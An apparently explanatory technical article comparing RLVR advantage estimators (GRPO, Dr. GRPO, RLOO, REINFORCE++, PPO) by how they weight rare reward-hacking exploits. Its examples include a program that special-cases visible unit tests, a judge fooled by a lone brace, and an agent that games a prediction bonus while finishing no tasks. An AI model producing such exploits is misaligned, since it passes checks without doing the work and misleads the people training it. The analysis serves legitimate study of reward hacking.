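# Do PPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ or Dr. GRPO slow the growth of rare exploits compared with GRPO?

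## Exploits, rollouts and advantages

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers can be checked by a program, called the verifier. The model writes an answer to a maths problem or a coding task. The verifier compares the answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and an update to the model's parameters then makes accepted answers more likely. Developers use RLVR late in training, once the model can already write text and follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it as the newest of the three main kinds of post-training. Where no fixed rule can check an answer, developers often use a second language model, called a judge, instead of the verifier.

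Verifiers make mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the standard coding case, a program that passes the available tests but fails on inputs those tests omit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports a judge that accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer to 63% of the paper's maths problems. An exploit is an output that the verifier accepts even though it does not do the intended task. The verifier gives it the same reward as an honest solution, which is an accepted output that does the task.

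The more familiar term, reward hacking, usually describes a whole model rather than a single output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines it as a policy (the model in training) raising the reward it is trained on while the true objective falls. A model can produce exploits on a few tasks long before that happens, because legitimate gains on other tasks may keep the average true objective from falling.

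### One training step

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the many published algorithms to one short procedure:

1. Pick a prompt.
2. Sample several answers from the current model.
3. Check the answers and compute a weight for each one.
4. Update the model with those weights.

A hard coding task shows how an exploit gets through this loop. The prompt asks for a function that plans delivery routes and shows five test cases. The verifier runs those five tests and returns a reward of 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 is a working planner, but one in 1,000 special-cases the visible tests, using five if-statements that recognize the inputs and return the expected outputs.

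Each attempt is a rollout, one complete output that the model samples for a prompt during training. The rollouts for the same prompt in the same training step form a group of size G. Lyu and colleagues trained for 300 steps per run, with 32 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, or 256 rollouts per step.

The pass rate, p, is the probability that the verifier accepts a rollout for a given prompt. On the delivery task, p is about 0.001, and nearly all accepted rollouts use the exploit. With G = 8 rollouts per group, about one group in 125 contains an accepted rollout. In more than 99% of those groups, the accepted rollout is a lone success, meaning the only one in its group.

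A starting rate of one in a thousand may be too high. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from a small Qwen model before any special preparation, and only 19, or about one in 9,200, fell into any of 14 known exploit patterns. Those responses were answers to maths problems, and the patterns were tricks for fooling judges, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model special-cases unit tests. It does show how rare exploits can be at the start. Training can only reinforce an exploit that the model samples, and in the runs where Lyu and colleagues had not deliberately seeded the patterns beforehand, none of them took hold within 300 steps. Davis and Recht similarly point out that fine-tuning on correct answers has no data to use if nothing produces a correct answer.

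After the verifier has run, the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages. An advantage is a signed weight that sets how strongly, and in which direction, a rollout moves the model. The update has this form:

θ ← θ + η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, η for the learning rate (the size of the step), x for the prompt, yᵢ for the i-th rollout and Aᵢ for its advantage. π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives to that rollout, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it out of the update. The advantage estimator is the rule that computes the Aᵢ from the rewards.

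### What a baseline does

The simplest estimator weights each rollout by its reward, which is 1 if the rollout is accepted and 0 if it is rejected. On average this moves the model in the right direction, but it is noisy. On an easy prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, nine rollouts in ten get the same upward push, and because probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes mostly offset one another.

The usual remedy is to subtract a reference value, the baseline, from every reward. If b is the baseline, an accepted rollout gets 1 − b and a rejected one gets −b. This looks like a different instruction to the model. In expectation it is the same one, as long as b does not depend on the rollout whose reward it adjusts. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the short proof. The part of the expected update that comes from b is

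Σ_y π(y | x) · b · ∇ log π(y | x) = b · ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = b · ∇ 1 = 0

The middle step uses the identity π ∇ log π = ∇π. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A push applied equally to all outputs therefore changes none of their probabilities, because one output can gain probability only if others lose it.

A simplified model of the delivery task has one adjustable number (a logit) for each type of output. Without a baseline, the exploit's logit gets all its expected gain from the rare steps in which the exploit appears and receives a reward of 1. With a baseline of b = 0.5, the exploit's advantage is only 0.5, so those steps supply half as much gain. The failures supply the other half, because each now has an advantage of −0.5 and loses probability, some of which goes to the exploit. The total is still exactly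 p(1 − p), where p is the exploit's probability. A smaller positive advantage on the exploit is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the exploit will grow more slowly.

The baseline changes the noise in the gradient estimate. If the gradients ∇ log π are about equally long for all rollouts, which is only roughly true, the noise grows with the average squared weight, and a baseline equal to the pass rate minimizes that average. On the easy prompt with p = 0.9, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.09, but on the delivery task it falls only from 0.001 to 0.000999. A baseline therefore steadies training on easy prompts but barely reduces the noise on the task with the exploit, where the noise comes from whether any rollout is accepted.

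The proof covers only subtraction. Dividing the advantages by a number that differs from prompt to prompt does change the expected update, because it gives some prompts more weight than others, and much of the argument about exploits concerns such divisions. Davis and Recht point out that designers usually justify these weights as a way to reduce variance, but the weights also determine which function of the pass rate the algorithm optimizes.

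Five estimators matter here:

- GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
- Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right") keeps the subtraction and drops the division.
- RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, after a policy-gradient algorithm of 1992) compares each rollout with the average reward of the other rollouts in its group.
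- REINFORCE++ divides by one standard deviation that it computes over all rollouts of the training step.
- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward from the prompt and the tokens so far, and uses that prediction as the baseline.

The full algorithms also differ in how they limit update size and whether they penalize drift from the starting model, but these settings can be used with any of the five estimators.

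### Three meanings of slowing an exploit

The claim that an estimator slows an exploit can mean three things: the exploit grows more slowly, it has less relative weight, or its growth changes direction.

Speed is growth per training step. Lyu and colleagues measure it by the step at which an exploit takes off, meaning that its share of the test outputs has risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. If special-casing takes off at step 100 under one estimator and at step 200 under another, the second estimator has slowed it. This delay may matter little if the second estimator has also halved the pace of everything else, because doubling the learning rate should then roughly restore the original pace of both the exploit and the other learning. A delay helps when the run ends before the exploit takes off, or when someone is looking at the outputs in the meantime.

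Relative weight is how hard training pushes the exploit compared with honest learning on other prompts. For example, the model might train on both the delivery task and a second task that it solves honestly half the time. If an estimator cuts the push on the delivery task to a tenth and leaves the push on the second task unchanged, the model can gain honest skill while the exploit grows more slowly. A higher learning rate cannot undo this, since it scales both pushes together. Relative weight only matters when there is more than one prompt. Davis and Recht show that several popular algorithms maximize an increasing function of the pass rate, and that on a single question all increasing functions pose the same problem. With many questions, they write, it is hard to guess how the choice of function affects training in practice.

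In the strongest sense, slowing an exploit means that it stops growing or even shrinks. This can happen, at least in a very small system. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer per problem. When each wrong answer counted as correct on only one problem, the wrong share of accepted answers fell during training from about 0.13 to 0.025. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 0.16, with an error margin wide enough to include no change. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because the problems share parameters, so an answer becomes more likely with each problem that accepts it and less likely, through the baseline, with each problem that rejects it.

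That experiment provides limited evidence about estimators for two reasons. First, whether a wrong answer grew or shrank also depended on the step size. At the two largest learning rates, even the wrong answers that only one problem accepted grew in all ten repetitions. Second, the comparison between narrowly and widely accepted answers used the same estimator throughout, so the difference came from which problems accepted the answer. This comparison doesn't show whether a different estimator could change whether an exploit grows or shrinks.

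"Shrinks" should also be read carefully. Moya and colleagues distinguish the probability that the model produces an exploit from the exploit's share of accepted outputs, and note that the share can fall while the probability grows. Suppose training raises special-casing on the delivery task from 0.1% of rollouts to 1%, and working planners from almost nothing to 9%. The exploit is then ten times as common, even though its share of accepted rollouts has fallen from nearly all to a tenth.

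People disagree about GRPO and its rivals partly because they mean different things by "slowing". The case for Dr. GRPO is mostly about relative weight. Lambert notes that dropping the division gives less weight to questions where nearly every rollout failed and a few passed, and the delivery task is such a question. The opposing claim, that the choice of estimator changes only how fast an exploit spreads, is mostly about direction. Both could be true of the same pair of training runs. Comparing the runs at equal step counts shows speed, and comparing them at equal honest accuracy shows relative weight. Direction shows only in whether the exploit rises or falls as training goes on.

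## The case for dropping the per-group standard deviation

A rare exploit is usually the only successful rollout in its group. GRPO's critics object that dividing by the group standard deviation gives such a rollout the largest positive advantage a pass/fail verifier can produce.

### The formulas and a lone success

Write R₁, …, R_G for the rewards in a group, μ for their mean and σ for their standard deviation. The advantages of rollout i are then:

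- GRPO: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ
- Dr. GRPO: Aᵢ = Rᵢ − μ
- RLOO: Aᵢ = Rᵢ − bᵢ, where bᵢ is the mean reward of the other G − 1 rollouts

Dr. GRPO comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought RLOO to language models, where they used it with a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) instead of a verifier. Unlike RLOO's baseline, Dr. GRPO's group mean includes the rollout's own reward, but this only shrinks the advantage by a constant factor:

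bᵢ = (Gμ − Rᵢ) / (G − 1)

Rᵢ − bᵢ = (G·Rᵢ − Gμ) / (G − 1) = G/(G − 1) · (Rᵢ − μ)

RLOO's advantage is therefore Dr. GRPO's times G/(G − 1), which is 8/7 for groups of eight. A slightly lower learning rate cancels the difference. With G = 8 and rewards of 1 and 0, the numbers are:

| Estimator | Lone success | Each of the 7 failures | Success in a half-solved group | Lone success relative to half-solved |
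|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | 2.65 times |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.875 | −0.125 | +0.50 | 1.75 times |
| RLOO | +1.00 | −0.14 | +0.57 | 1.75 times |

The estimators are best compared on the last column, because changing the learning rate multiplies every other entry in a row by the same number. All three estimators give a lone success more weight than a success in a half-solved group, because its reward is further above the group's mean. Dividing by σ increases the ratio of the two weights by a further factor of about 1.5.

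### The difficulty bias

Liu and colleagues call this extra factor a question-level difficulty bias. The standard deviation is small when nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all pass, so dividing by it gives more weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the current model.

For exploits, hard prompts matter most. On the delivery task, nearly all accepted rollouts are exploits. Suppose the model special-cases a second task just as often, in one attempt out of 1,000, but solves it legitimately half the time. Only about one accepted rollout in 500 on that task is an exploit. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to the prompt where the verifier's acceptance is the weakest evidence that the model did the work. If exploits generally make up a larger share of accepted outputs on hard prompts, dropping the division shifts training towards prompts with more reliable rewards.

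That premise is plausible for test-based coding tasks, where only exploits can earn reward on an impossible task. It is less plausible for exploits that work regardless of difficulty. The judge that accepted a lone opening brace on most maths problems presumably accepted it on some easy ones too. On an easy problem, the brace would be in the same group as honest solutions and would get the same advantage as they do, with or without the division by the standard deviation.

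GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts can also help an exploit once it has spread. Suppose seven of eight rollouts on the delivery task special-case the tests, and the eighth writes a real planner that fails one test. GRPO gives the planner an advantage of −2.65, while Dr. GRPO gives it −0.875. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore strengthens the push toward the exploit both when it first appears and when it is replacing the last real solutions.

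### The size of the whole update

The update averages over all eight rollouts, and the seven failures have small advantages, so an advantage of 2.65 on one rollout does not make the prompt's total update 2.65 times its usual size. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact total for pass/fail rewards.

Suppose the verifier accepts k of the G rollouts. The standard deviation is then σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. Let s₊ be the average of ∇ log π over the accepted rollouts and s₋ the average over the rejected ones. Under GRPO, each accepted rollout has an advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ and each rejected one has −(k/G)/σ. Adding up the contributions and dividing by G gives

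[k(G − k)/G²] / σ · (s₊ − s₋) = σ · (s₊ − s₋)

because k(G − k)/G² is σ². Dr. GRPO skips the division, so its update is σ² · (s₊ − s₋). The third method in the title, DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), discards groups in which σ is zero, samples replacements, and otherwise uses GRPO's update. Bay and Yearick conclude that the three methods differ only in what they do with σ. They set aside the methods' other differences, such as how they treat response length and limit the size of an update.

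The identity is awkward for the critics because it means that all three methods move the model in the same direction for any given group, away from the rejected rollouts and towards the accepted ones. If the only accepted rollout is an exploit, Dr. GRPO also moves the model towards it, but by a shorter step.

If the contrast s₊ − s₋ is about equally long in both cases, GRPO gives a group of eight with one success an update of size 0.33 and a half-solved group an update of size 0.5, so the first update is about two-thirds as large as the second. Under Dr. GRPO the sizes are 0.11 and 0.25, so the first is 44% as large. Dropping the division by the standard deviation therefore cuts the relative weight of the lone success by about a third.

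The cut grows with group size. It is a factor of G / (2√(G − 1)), which is 1.5 for groups of 8, 2.1 for 16 and 4.0 for 64. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger for developers who sample many rollouts per prompt.

Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on a realistic mix of prompts using Big-Math, which lists a Llama model's success rate on each of 215,608 maths problems. They counted problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% as extreme. With very large groups, these problems would supply 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. The gap narrows because most small groups on extreme problems contain only failures or only successes, and so produce no update. The extreme category also includes very easy problems, so the shift towards hard ones is smaller still.

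The same simulation shows how such a shift adds up over training. It ran for 150 steps on 6,000 prompts, each with a single parameter that set its pass rate. The quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Nothing in the simulation depends on whether the accepted answers are honest, so the hardest prompts could also represent tasks like the delivery task, on which only an exploit passes. On that reading, the exploit reached 88% of rollouts under Dr. GRPO instead of 99%, so Dr. GRPO delayed it but did not prevent it. Some of the delay may also come from smaller updates, because at the same learning rate Dr. GRPO's steps are half the size of GRPO's even on groups in which half the rollouts pass. And since the prompts shared no parameters, the run could not test whether faster learning on honest tasks would have displaced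 the exploit.

### Where the division does the most damage

The best experimental evidence against dividing by the standard deviation, σ, comes from graded rewards, which can take values between full success and failure. Suppose the delivery task's verifier gave a reward of 0.2 for each test passed, and one rollout passed a single test by hard-coding its answer while the other seven passed none. GRPO would give that rollout an advantage of +2.65, the same as it gives a lone rollout that passes all five tests, because scaling every reward in a group by the same number also scales σ, and the factor cancels. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ, would give it 0.175.

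*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that this can fail badly. Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a reward of 10 for finishing the task and 0 for failing. At each step the model also predicted what it would observe next, and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. These bonuses could total at most 0.1 per attempt, or 1% of the reward for finishing the task.

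When every attempt in a group failed, however, the task rewards were all equal. Only the prediction bonus and a similarly small penalty for invalid actions varied, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled those small differences up to a standard deviation of 1. In such groups, Wang measured advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9, against about 0.1 without the division. The software computed the standard deviation over every step of every attempt, up to 200 values at a time, which allows much larger advantages than a group of four whole attempts would.

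The main comparison changed one setting at a time:

| Prediction reward | Division by σ | All-failed groups | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Kept | 1.0% |
| Yes | No | Kept | 51.6% |
| Yes | Yes | Dropped | 39.6% |
| No | Yes | Kept | 49.5% |
| No | No | Kept | 52.6% |

The collapsed model had settled into a predictable routine. It predicted its observations perfectly but used all 50 steps of each attempt and finished no tasks. Shrinking the bonus did not help. Runs with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed, as the cancellation implies they should while the bonus supplies most of the variation. Switching off the division after the collapse had begun did not help either. A model resumed this way 70 steps into its collapse scored zero at all 11 later checks.

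This is the strongest evidence that an advantage estimator can change where training ends up, as well as how fast it gets there. The run without the division used a single random seed, but the gap of about 50 percentage points is far larger than the measurement error of about 3.4, and the collapse recurred in eleven runs across model sizes and settings. The division alone did not cause the collapse, since the model trained with the division but no prediction reward did fine. The model also had to be able to influence the prediction reward. When Wang replaced that reward with random noise of the same variance, success fell to 23.4% but the model did not lock into a routine.

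Noise causes a milder version of the same problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat a reward as the true quality of a response plus random error. If all eight responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the variation in their scores is error, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it to the size of a real difference in quality on another prompt. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on general chat prompts, using a separate reward model to score its answers. Removing the division from GRPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by another language model, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, the rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error ranges overlap slightly. They found that the division made little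 difference on maths problems with rewards of 0 or 1.

Some developers have already stopped dividing by the per-group standard deviation. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, dropped it when they trained on a blend of rubric scores, overall grades and code checks.

### Why the evidence transfers poorly to pass/fail exploits

With rewards of only 0 and 1, a group in which every attempt fails has zero advantages, so the prompt drops out of the update. In a mixed group, the standard deviation is smallest when there is a single success or a single failure. It is then √(G − 1)/G, where G is the group size, so the division multiplies advantages by at most G/√(G − 1), which is about 3 for groups of 8 and about 8 for groups of 64. By comparison, the division enlarged advantages 50 to 90 times in the ALFWorld runs. A half-solved group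 already gets a factor of 2, so a pass/fail exploit in a group of 8 gains only the relative factor of 1.5 worked out above.

The noise argument has a different gap, which is that the reward error behind an exploit isn't random. The delivery task's verifier accepts the special-casing program every time, so the reward is wrong but repeatable. Li and colleagues expect normalization to help when rewards are reliable, meaning that real differences outweigh random error. A verifier with a stable loophole meets that condition. Their null result on maths is therefore weak evidence about exploits in either direction.

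Many real reward schemes, however, fall between the two cases. A developer may add a small bonus for correct formatting or a small penalty for length to a pass/fail reward. On prompts that the model always fails, those small terms are the only differences within the group, and GRPO enlarges them as it did the prediction bonus. A model could then learn to improve the formatting of its failed answers. The critics' case is strong for this kind of exploit, and it applies on the hard prompts where a pure pass/fail reward would give no training signal.

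The results in *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) seem at first to add support. The researchers trained language-model agents on games and other multi-turn tasks, and sorted the prompts by how much the rewards varied within a group. When the rewards varied little, the part of the update that came from them was weak, but the part from regularization (terms that keep the model close to its starting point and its outputs varied) did not shrink. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a model trained only on the highest-variance quarter of prompts reached 21.1% success, compared with 11.0% for one trained only on the lowest-variance quarter.

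That is good evidence that a model learns less from low-variance groups, at least with Sokoban's graded rewards, but it doesn't show that dividing by σ makes things worse. The paper's formal analysis uses advantages without the division, and there the reward signal is too weak relative to regularization. Dividing by σ strengthens the signal in low-variance groups, which might help as easily as hurt, but it can't remove the random error that comes with the signal.

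The same paper also reports a result that counts against dropping the standard deviation. On FrozenLake, a navigation game on slippery ice with a pass/fail reward, the best success rate was 70.9% under GRPO and 23.2% under Dr. GRPO. On the other three tasks, Sokoban and two kinds of maths problem, the two algorithms were within a percentage point of each other. The FrozenLake gap is one result on one task and could be due to chance, but we would expect it if the model had to learn from rare honest successes and Dr. GRPO gave them too little weight.

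That drawback is built into the method because the advantage formulas use only the rewards. An honest lone success on a hard problem gets the same advantage as a lone exploit, +2.65 under GRPO and +0.875 under Dr. GRPO. Dropping the division therefore reduces the exploit's weight relative to prompts that the model solves more often, but not relative to the honest success. With groups of eight, a developer could restore the old rate of learning on hard problems by raising the learning rate about threefold. This would also restore the full update toward lone exploits, and it would make updates on half-solved prompts 1.5 times as large as under GRPO.

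Whether to drop the standard deviation depends on what the rare successes are. If most are special-cased tests, Dr. GRPO gives up little that the developer wanted, but if most are first solutions to hard problems, it slows the learning that the run was meant to produce. The verifier cannot distinguish these cases, but a developer could by reading a sample of the lone successes before choosing an estimator.

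Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO does not isolate the effect of dropping σ, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each rollout's contribution by its length in tokens. That division gives a short accepted rollout a larger update per token than a long one, so it could favour an exploit made of five if-statements over a full planner. Dr. GRPO might therefore weaken short exploits for a reason unrelated to σ, although this would not apply if the model reasons for pages before writing the if-statements, since the rollout is then long. Liu and colleagues made both changes together when they compared the two algorithms on maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They mainly found that wrong answers became shorter, and they did not track exploits.

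RLOO offers a partial test of this argument, because its advantages match Dr. GRPO's up to a constant factor. If dividing by the standard deviation were the main cause of exploit growth, models trained with RLOO should hack their rewards less than models trained with GRPO, but at least one experiment has found the opposite.

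## The case for normalizing over the whole batch

Unlike Dr. GRPO and RLOO, REINFORCE++ still divides by the standard deviation, but computes it over the whole batch, often a thousand rollouts or more. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *REINFORCE++* that this makes training steadier and reduces overfitting. They also claim that it avoids the reward hacking they think they see in GRPO.

### The charges against per-prompt statistics

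The theoretical objection to GRPO is that its advantage is biased. A rollout's reward affects both the numerator, Rᵢ − μ, and the standard deviation that divides it, so the average advantage over many groups of eight differs from the value unlimited rollouts would give.

This bias slows the growth of a rare exploit, though. If the pass rate is 0.001 and the group is unlimited, an accepted rollout gets an advantage of √(0.999/0.001), or about +31.6. In a group of eight it gets at most +2.65, because even one success in eight is a pass rate of 12.5%.

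Hu and colleagues also warn that the advantage can explode when the rewards in a group are similar, because the standard deviation approaches zero. That happened with graded rewards in Wang's ALFWorld runs, but with pass/fail rewards in groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantage at most about threefold.

The overfitting objection is that GRPO gives a rollout a positive advantage for beating the other attempts at the same prompt, however bad they are. Hu and colleagues think this teaches the model to win within each group instead of earning high rewards overall. In *Part I*, a comparison of training tricks for reasoning models, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) restate the argument as a warning that too much optimization within one prompt can produce reward hacking, especially when the responses vary little. The two papers are not independent, since Jian Hu is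 an author of both.

This argument is somewhat persuasive when rewards are graded, because a mediocre answer can look excellent beside seven terrible ones. It is much weaker when the verifier only passes or fails answers. The special-casing program on the delivery task gets the maximum reward of 1, so it scores above the batch average just as it scores above seven failed planners, and the wider comparison can't show that it is an exploit.

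### Two versions of the estimator

The original REINFORCE++ needs only one rollout per prompt, although it also works with several:

1. Compute the reward of each rollout.
2. Subtract a penalty for drift from the starting model. The penalty at each token covers the drift from that token to the end of the rollout.
3. Subtract the mean of these values over the whole batch.
4. Divide by their standard deviation over the whole batch.

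The second version, REINFORCE++ with baseline, needs a group of rollouts for each prompt:

1. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward, as Dr. GRPO does.
2. Divide the results by their standard deviation over the whole batch.

The second version also subtracts the batch mean before dividing, but this changes nothing because the differences within each group already add up to zero. The drift penalty moves out of the reward and into a separate term of the training objective.

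The paper's emphasis changed during 2025. The January version, by Jian Hu alone, presented REINFORCE++ as a simple policy-gradient method that used PPO's stabilizing techniques without its critic. A later draft said the batch mean prevented overfitting, and put the group-mean version in an appendix. The November version includes a proof that GRPO's estimator is biased, focuses on the batch-wide standard deviation, and recommends the group-mean version for complex tasks.

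That recommendation is hard to reconcile with the overfitting argument. If comparing a rollout with others in its group encourages the model to beat the others, subtracting the group mean should do so too. Hu and colleagues bring back the subtraction for a practical reason. When a model uses tools over several turns, many groups contain only failures. Subtracting the group mean sets the advantages of those failures to zero, whereas the original version keeps them in the update.

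According to the *REINFORCE++* guide for Swift, a training library, the REINFORCE++ setting divides by the standard deviation of the group-centred rewards, while GRPO's "batch" option divides by that of the raw rewards. The raw rewards usually have a larger standard deviation because they also vary with prompt difficulty, so dividing by it usually gives smaller advantages.

### One exploit among 1,024 rollouts

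Liu, Liu and colleagues trained with 128 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, for 1,024 rollouts per step. The figures in this example are calculated from the formulas, ignoring the drift penalty, and are not results from any of the papers.

If half of all 1,024 rollouts pass, the batch mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The original version then gives every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. An exploit gets the same +1 whether it is the only success in its group or one of eight.

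Now suppose the exploit is the only success in the whole batch. The batch mean is 1/1,024 and the standard deviation is √1,023/1,024, or about 0.031, so the exploit's advantage is √1,023, or about +32. If we subtract group means, it is about +30. GRPO would give it the usual +2.65.

A more ordinary batch has 64 half-solved groups, one group with a lone success and 63 uniform groups, meaning groups in which all rollouts pass or all fail. If 31 of the uniform groups pass and 32 fail, just under half of the rollouts pass overall. The advantages are:

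| Rollout | GRPO | REINFORCE++, batch mean | REINFORCE++, group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary batch: lone success | +2.65 | +1.01 | +2.47 |
| Ordinary batch: success in a half-solved group | +1.00 | +1.01 | +1.41 |
| Ordinary batch: success in an all-pass group | 0 | +1.01 | 0 |
| Ordinary batch: failure in an all-fail group | 0 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Only success among 1,024 | +2.65 | +32.0 | +29.9 |

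In the group-mean column, the lone success gets 2.47/1.41 = 1.75 times the advantage of a success in a half-solved group. Dr. GRPO gives exactly the same ratio, because both advantages in this column are divided by the same number. Swift's raw-reward option would give +1.75 and +1.00 in this batch, which is also the same ratio.

The original version's ratio is even better, at 1, but its failures get large negative advantages, which also help the exploit. Eight honest failures on the delivery task each get an advantage of −0.99, which can raise the probability of the special-casing program even in a step where the model did not sample it.

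Subtracting a common baseline doesn't change the expected update, so under both versions of REINFORCE++, as under Dr. GRPO and RLOO, each prompt's expected update is proportional to the gradient of its pass rate, apart from small corrections for finite samples. All four therefore reduce the relative weight on hard prompts by the same amount compared with GRPO.

*SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training agents over multiple turns, makes this point formally. A batch's mean and standard deviation are the same for every sample in it, so normalizing by them doesn't change the solution of that update's optimization problem. A group's standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt and can change the solution. *SeeUPO* treats this as an advantage of batch normalization, because it preserves the paper's convergence guarantees. The same property helps exploits, because if special-casing maximizes the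 verifier's reward on the delivery task before normalization, it still does afterwards.

The common divisor does change the size of the step, and it does so unevenly over training. In the group-mean version, the variance of the batch is the average of the group variances:

σ_batch² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_M²) / M

Here M is the number of groups. Uniform groups add zero to the batch variance, so if only one group is mixed, σ_batch is that group's standard deviation divided by √M. Its advantages are then √M times as large as under GRPO. For 128 groups the factor is 11.3, which raises an advantage of +2.65 to +29.9.

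The multiplier is therefore largest when successes are scarce. With batch normalization, a lone exploit gets an advantage about 12 times as large in an otherwise unsuccessful batch as in the ordinary batch above, while under Dr. GRPO it gets +0.875 in both. If all the other groups are either half-solved or uniform, the group-mean version gives the exploit a larger advantage than GRPO does when fewer than 56 of them are half-solved. Batch normalization could therefore speed up an exploit that the model finds early, before it has learned much else.

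This also weakens the claim that a large batch makes the estimator nearly unbiased. Hu and colleagues reason that the batch mean and standard deviation are close to constant with about 1,024 samples, but this doesn't hold when successes are rare. The standard deviation is 0.031 with one success in 1,024 and 0.062 with four, so each success gets about half the advantage when there are four as when there is only one. On such tasks, the stability of the standard deviation depends far more on the number of successes than on the number of rollouts.

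An advantage of +32 can move the model less than 32 times as far as an advantage of +1. REINFORCE++ uses PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to increase an output's probability beyond a set ratio, though clipping has no effect on the first update from a fresh batch. Many developers also cap the gradient's length, and adaptive optimizers partly cancel changes in its scale. These settings determine how much of the twelvefold difference remains.

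The case for batch normalization is stronger when rewards are graded. Suppose the lone success in the ordinary batch is replaced by a failure that earns a formatting bonus of 0.1, so that all eight responses in its group fail. GRPO still gives the formatted failure an advantage of +2.65, but the group-mean version gives it only about +0.25, because the batch's standard deviation comes mostly from real successes on other prompts.

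The protection disappears if the whole batch fails. If the formatting bonus is then the only difference among the 1,024 rewards, batch normalization enlarges it to about +30. The original version has a similar weakness. When every rollout fails, only the drift penalty varies, and dividing by the batch's standard deviation scales it up until it dominates the update. A developer can avoid both problems by skipping batches that contain no success or by setting a minimum value for the divisor.

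### What the experiments measured

Hu and colleagues compared the algorithms in several settings:

| Training task | Measure | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat, with a reward model | Chat-Arena-Hard score | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| 30 AIME 2024 competition problems | Accuracy on those problems (%) | 95.0 | 71.0 |
| The same 30 problems | AIME 2025, one attempt (%) | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Logic puzzles | Average score | 55.7 | 62.1 |
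| About 8,000 MATH problems | MATH-500, one attempt (%) | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| The same MATH problems | AIME 2024, eight attempts (%) | 18.96 | 21.04 |
| Maths with Python tools | Average competition accuracy (%) | 22.58 | 24.10 |

The last row uses the group-mean version, and the other rows use the original. These experiments measure benchmark scores, overfitting and accuracy on problems outside the training set, but none of them counts exploits.

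The claim about reward hacking comes from the chat experiment, in which Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. With GRPO, the reward rose quickly, and so did the KL divergence, which measures how far the model had moved from its starting point. They took the combination as a sign of reward hacking.

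It could equally mean that GRPO was learning faster. The final scores were practically tied, and GRPO's answers were only about 3% longer, at 860 tokens against 832. Besides using different divisors, GRPO sampled four responses per prompt and REINFORCE++ one, and they applied the drift penalty differently. To show hacking, someone would have to read the high-reward answers, or score them with a measure not used in training, and find that they were worse than the reward indicated.

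The run on 30 competition problems is the most relevant to exploits, because a model that has memorized 30 answers can satisfy the verifier without working anything out. The model trained with GRPO seems to have memorized them, since it scored 95% on the training problems and 0% on the next year's problems. With REINFORCE++, the model learned the training problems more slowly and solved slightly more new ones, but scoring 71% on the training set and 2.5% on the test set is also severe overfitting. The comparison does not show how well the REINFORCE++ model would generalize after reaching 95% on the training set, so REINFORCE++ may only delay the overfitting.

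Hu and colleagues report a stronger contrast in a test with 16 attempts per problem, where REINFORCE++ scored 40.0% and GRPO 0.4%. The GRPO figure is odd because the 2025 competition has 30 problems, so solving even one would score 3.3%. The 0.4 could be an average over extra samples, or it could be a fraction, in which case the two algorithms tied at 40%.

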